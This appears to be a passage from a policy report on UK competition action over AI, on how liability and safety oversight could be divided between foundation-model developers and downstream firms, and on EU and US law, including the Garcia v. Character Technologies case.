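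In June 2026, the CMA imposed three binding requirements on Google. The first, which the CMA described as a world first, requires Google to let publishers keep their search content out of its AI features and to attribute that content properly. The other two require it to rank results fairly, including in generative AI features, and to let users transfer their data. The publisher rule does not oblige Google to pay publishers, but the CMA told Parliament that it was ready to consider payment if they still could not get a fair exchange.

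The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), issued on 16 October, would designate Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Word and Teams. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Part of the concern is Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft builds into these products. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that many Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat at no extra charge. This resembles the 2023 report's example of an incumbent adding AI to office software that customers already use, though a free assistant may also be good value.

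Consumer law already applies without any designation. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) stressed that companies must give clear information and fair terms for AI agents, as for any other product. Consumer law therefore makes part of the accountability principle legally binding, at least between a company and the consumers who use its product.

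Most of this action concerns cloud computing, search and office software, where large firms had power before foundation models arrived. None of it directly regulates the terms on which developers supply foundation models to other businesses.

### The 2023 uncertainties in late 2026

Open models have survived as competitors. Of the models released between September 2023 and March 2024, the CMA listed 52 as open and 21 as closed or limited, although these labels cover only part of the total. By late 2026 the strongest open models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the closed leaders. Open models give businesses an alternative for many tasks, but the models still have to run on chips, so they do not remove dependence on the cloud.

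On data, the market has moved closer to what the CMA feared. By 2024 developers were obtaining data through partnerships and licensing deals, and generating it artificially. Large platforms may get data more cheaply, because a publisher that depends on Google or Meta for its audience cannot easily refuse them its content. The Google rule addresses this for search. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026), the CMA also opened an investigation in October 2026 into Meta's terms for businesses, which could let Meta use material from businesses' websites to develop AI features. The CMA has made no finding. If publishers gain more control over their content, Google and Meta will lose some of their advantage, but smaller developers may still be unable to afford licences.

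Partnerships have become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. In November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic, which already had backing from Amazon and Google. These deals make each developer less dependent on a single partner. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft now all supply Anthropic with computing power while selling AI products that compete with its own, so the conflict of interest the CMA described in 2023 remains.

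## Where liability and oversight should sit

In its accountability principle, the CMA asked developers and deployers to take responsibility for the information their products give consumers, but it did not specify how to divide that responsibility. Liability rules make a firm pay after harm occurs. Oversight rules set duties in advance, such as testing a model, and let a regulator enforce them. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether these burdens should fall mainly on the model developer, mainly on the firms that adapt and use the model, or on both.

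### The case for the model developer

Few organizations develop foundation models, so a regulator can watch them more easily than the thousands of firms that build on their work. Developers are also often the only ones who can fix a fault. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines several typical arrangements. In one, a company uses another firm's model through an API but cannot change the model or its training data, so the developer has to make any correction. The developer can also block prohibited uses and monitor what its customers do.

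Brown finds a precedent in a 1916 case, in which New York's highest court held that Buick had to test the parts of its cars before selling them, because neither the buyer nor the dealer could see into the manufacturing process. The parallel with AI is imperfect because Buick had bought the wheel that failed from another company, so it was upstream of the dealer but downstream of the wheel maker. The ruling supports holding responsible whoever could have tested the finished product, which in AI may be the firm that assembled it.

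The main objection is that developers cannot foresee every use. The same model may end up in hundreds of products, and if customers can download it, the developer may never learn what they do with it. European policymakers have discussed a compromise from the drug and chemical industries, where producers are normally exempt from liability for misuse but face growing pressure to consider misuse they could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable misuse is hard to define for a model that will attempt almost any written task.

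### The case for the downstream firm

A model that is harmless in a grammar checker may be dangerous in a medical screening tool. The firm that chooses how to use the model knows who will be affected and how a mistake would harm them. In 2023 the UK government relied on this reasoning when it left AI mostly to existing sector regulators, who deal with the companies that supply products and services. Those companies are also more likely to be in Britain, where a British regulator can reach them.

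In a 2022 open letter that Brown discusses, European civil society groups campaigning for strict duties on developers accepted that the companies deploying a system are best placed to arrange human oversight, keep logs and test it for their own use. But they thought moving every duty downstream would make AI less safe, because those companies usually lack the skills and access to change the model.

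In principle, a small firm could solve this with a contract that requires the developer to supply documentation and fix the faults the firm reports. But large providers can insist on their standard contracts, which leaves the small firm with a legal duty it cannot meet.

Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that many systems produce far too much output for people to check. Reviewers can check a sample, but they will probably miss rare failures. In some applications, people also react too slowly to prevent the harm.

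### The case for sharing responsibility

Kretschmer and colleagues, who work in law and economics, want to regulate AI mainly through liability, divided between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from. A firm that may have to pay for a breach has a reason to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it.

A model can become wrong because the world has changed since its training, or because someone has deliberately altered the data to influence its answers. Retraining would help in both cases, but it is expensive and may cost a firm more than the firm gains, even when society would benefit. Liability can give the firm a stronger incentive to retrain, provided it falls on a firm that can retrain the model.

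*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a risk that arises only when components from different suppliers interact. Sharing liability also suits this risk, because there may be no single careless firm to blame.

Brown proposes dividing the work by asking who has the information, who has or could be given an incentive to act, who can act most effectively, and what contracts can assign. Suppose a company buys a complete system and trains it further on its own data. The developer would document the original training and repair the faults that the company reports, while the company would test the altered system and monitor it in use. Someone should also save a dated copy of the system when harm occurs, because a later update may erase the evidence of what went wrong.

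Each firm may rely on the others to prevent harm. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the engineers Widder and Nafus studied already showed signs of it, since nearly all saw addressing harm as another team's job. One legal answer is joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full amount from any of the responsible firms. That firm must then recover what it can from the rest. Victims don't have to work out each firm's share, but a rich developer may end up paying for the mistakes of a bankrupt customer.

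### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simple game to compare rules for developers, downstream firms and both. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to $s_0$, and the downstream firm then raises it to its final level, $s_1$. Customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue equals $s_1$, and in this example the two firms split it equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.

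$$\text{Developer's profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - s_0^2$$

$$\text{Downstream firm's profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens once it has added 0.25. The developer raises safety to 0.25, the downstream firm raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

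Now suppose the law requires only the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 the firms were already achieving. If the developer invests nothing, the downstream firm must supply all 0.4 itself. It earns 0.2 and spends 0.16, and the remaining 0.04 is still better than leaving the market. The developer collects 0.2 at no cost, more than its earlier 0.1875, so it invests nothing and final safety falls to 0.4.

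The developer could not have done this before the rule, because if it had invested nothing, the downstream firm would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The legal minimum guarantees that the downstream firm will do the work. With these numbers, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

| Legal minimum | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
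|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 downstream | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 downstream | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 upstream | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues work through the first and last cases themselves, and the others follow from their formulas if the revenue split stays equal.

Both firms do better in the last row than with no rule, but they do not agree to it voluntarily because the developer moves first. Once the developer has raised safety to 0.5, the downstream firm would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1. If it stops there, the developer earns 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. Legal minimums on both firms prevent the downstream firm from stopping early, which may help explain why some companies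 ask for regulation.

A strict rule on the downstream firm alone also brings safety to 1, but the developer then does just enough to keep that firm in business and takes all the profit. A downstream rule reduces safety in this game only if it is weak.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum safety standard for downstream firms will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful minimums grows with the developer's share. But the result depends on customers paying for safety, which they may not do when the harm falls on other people. A real regulator also has no scale for distinguishing 0.4 from 0.5, so it could set a minimum that is too weak without knowing it.

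### A model in which the rule does not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result with a more detailed model of the market. One developer invests in safety and then negotiates an access fee separately with each of several downstream firms, which add their own safety work and compete for customers. Accidents cost the downstream firms money, while the developer pays no damages. In this model, a legal minimum on the downstream firms' safety work never lowers the developer's safety investment or the total.

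The timing of the payment explains much of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms agree on revenue shares before either invests, and the developer gets its share whoever does the work. In Tsoy's market, the fee comes after the developer invests and depends on the model's value to the customer minus the cost of any remaining safety work. A developer that leaves more of that work to its customers therefore can't charge them as much. Tsoy also points to the earlier game's simplified costs and lack of competition between downstream firms.

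The developer may still invest too little. Suppose an improvement would cost the developer £60,000 and save each of ten customers £10,000. The improvement is worth making, since it saves £100,000 in total. But if the developer can capture only half of that saving through higher fees, it would gain £50,000 and decide against the improvement. The customers would together pay more, but each negotiates alone. A minimum standard for the developer or a subsidy could get the improvement made, although a very strict standard might drive the developer out of the market.

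Tsoy also finds that, contrary to a common assumption, moving part of the existing liability from downstream firms to the developer doesn't change anyone's investment in safety, because the developer raises its fees to match. Adding new liability usually encourages investment, but it can also discourage it by making the whole business less profitable.

The placement of liability can still matter in practice. A small firm that cannot pay a large claim has less to fear from it than a developer would. Tsoy's model includes no such firms, leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes perfect enforcement. Many small customers also pay a published price for each use of a foundation model and do not negotiate, so neither theoretical model describes them well.

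Both models also assume that downstream firms cannot make what they receive less safe. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues found in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that further training could undo an upstream developer's fairness constraint, although the constraint still limited how accurate and fair the final model could be. They tested more than 10,000 small image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

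### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act puts some duties on model developers and others on the providers of finished systems. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider must also give downstream firms enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This pushes back the accountability horizon by letting those firms see a little further up the chain. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose "systemic risk". Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test for serious risks and reduce them.

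Article 25 deals with firms that change their position in the chain. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings, if it does any of these things:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

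An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could fall under the third rule, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, an earlier draft would have let developers of general-purpose AI avoid the high-risk duties altogether if their instructions excluded high-risk uses in good faith.

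Modifying a model is a separate matter from repurposing a system. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a firm becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then generally cover only the modification. Few firms come near that threshold, so most remain outside Article 53. The test is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor guide to a modification's effect on safety. Hopkins and colleagues undid the constraint by retraining only the last layer of their classifiers, which took very little computing power.

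The two sets of duties also take effect at different times. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. For now, the Act therefore places more of the burden upstream, on model developers. This avoids the weak downstream rule that backfires in the game, but the duties of most developers concern documentation and don't set a minimum level of safety.

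### Product liability in Europe

Someone injured by an AI product will usually care more about compensation than documentation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and this includes AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

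The directive comes close to the shared position. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the defect. A foundation model inside an application could well be such a component. If both firms are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product, which protects a developer when a customer builds a badly designed product on a sound model. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability.

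Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps injured people who would struggle to trace a fault through a long supply chain. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a job applicant who loses an offer because of a biased model has no claim under it.

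A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped in such cases by making fault easier to prove under national law. Brown notes that it would also have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system suspected of causing damage to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with claims for discrimination or purely financial loss must still rely on each country's own rules.

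### An upstream supplier in an American court

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so courts apply older rules on defective products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company that ran the Character.AI app over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with the app's chatbots. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and she alleged that Google had supplied technology and helped integrate its models into the app.

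Google asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 the judge let the main claims proceed. She treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if it had substantially participated in building its models into the app.

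The ruling gives limited support to upstream liability. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and the claim depended on Google's alleged involvement in this particular product. A developer that sells the same API access to everyone would have a stronger defence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, is broader. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would matter most for AI agents, which can take steps that neither the developer nor the user asked for. If its final text does not require proof of carelessness, it would also cover harm that a system causes even when everyone takes proper care, a situation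 Mądry described to Congress in 2023.
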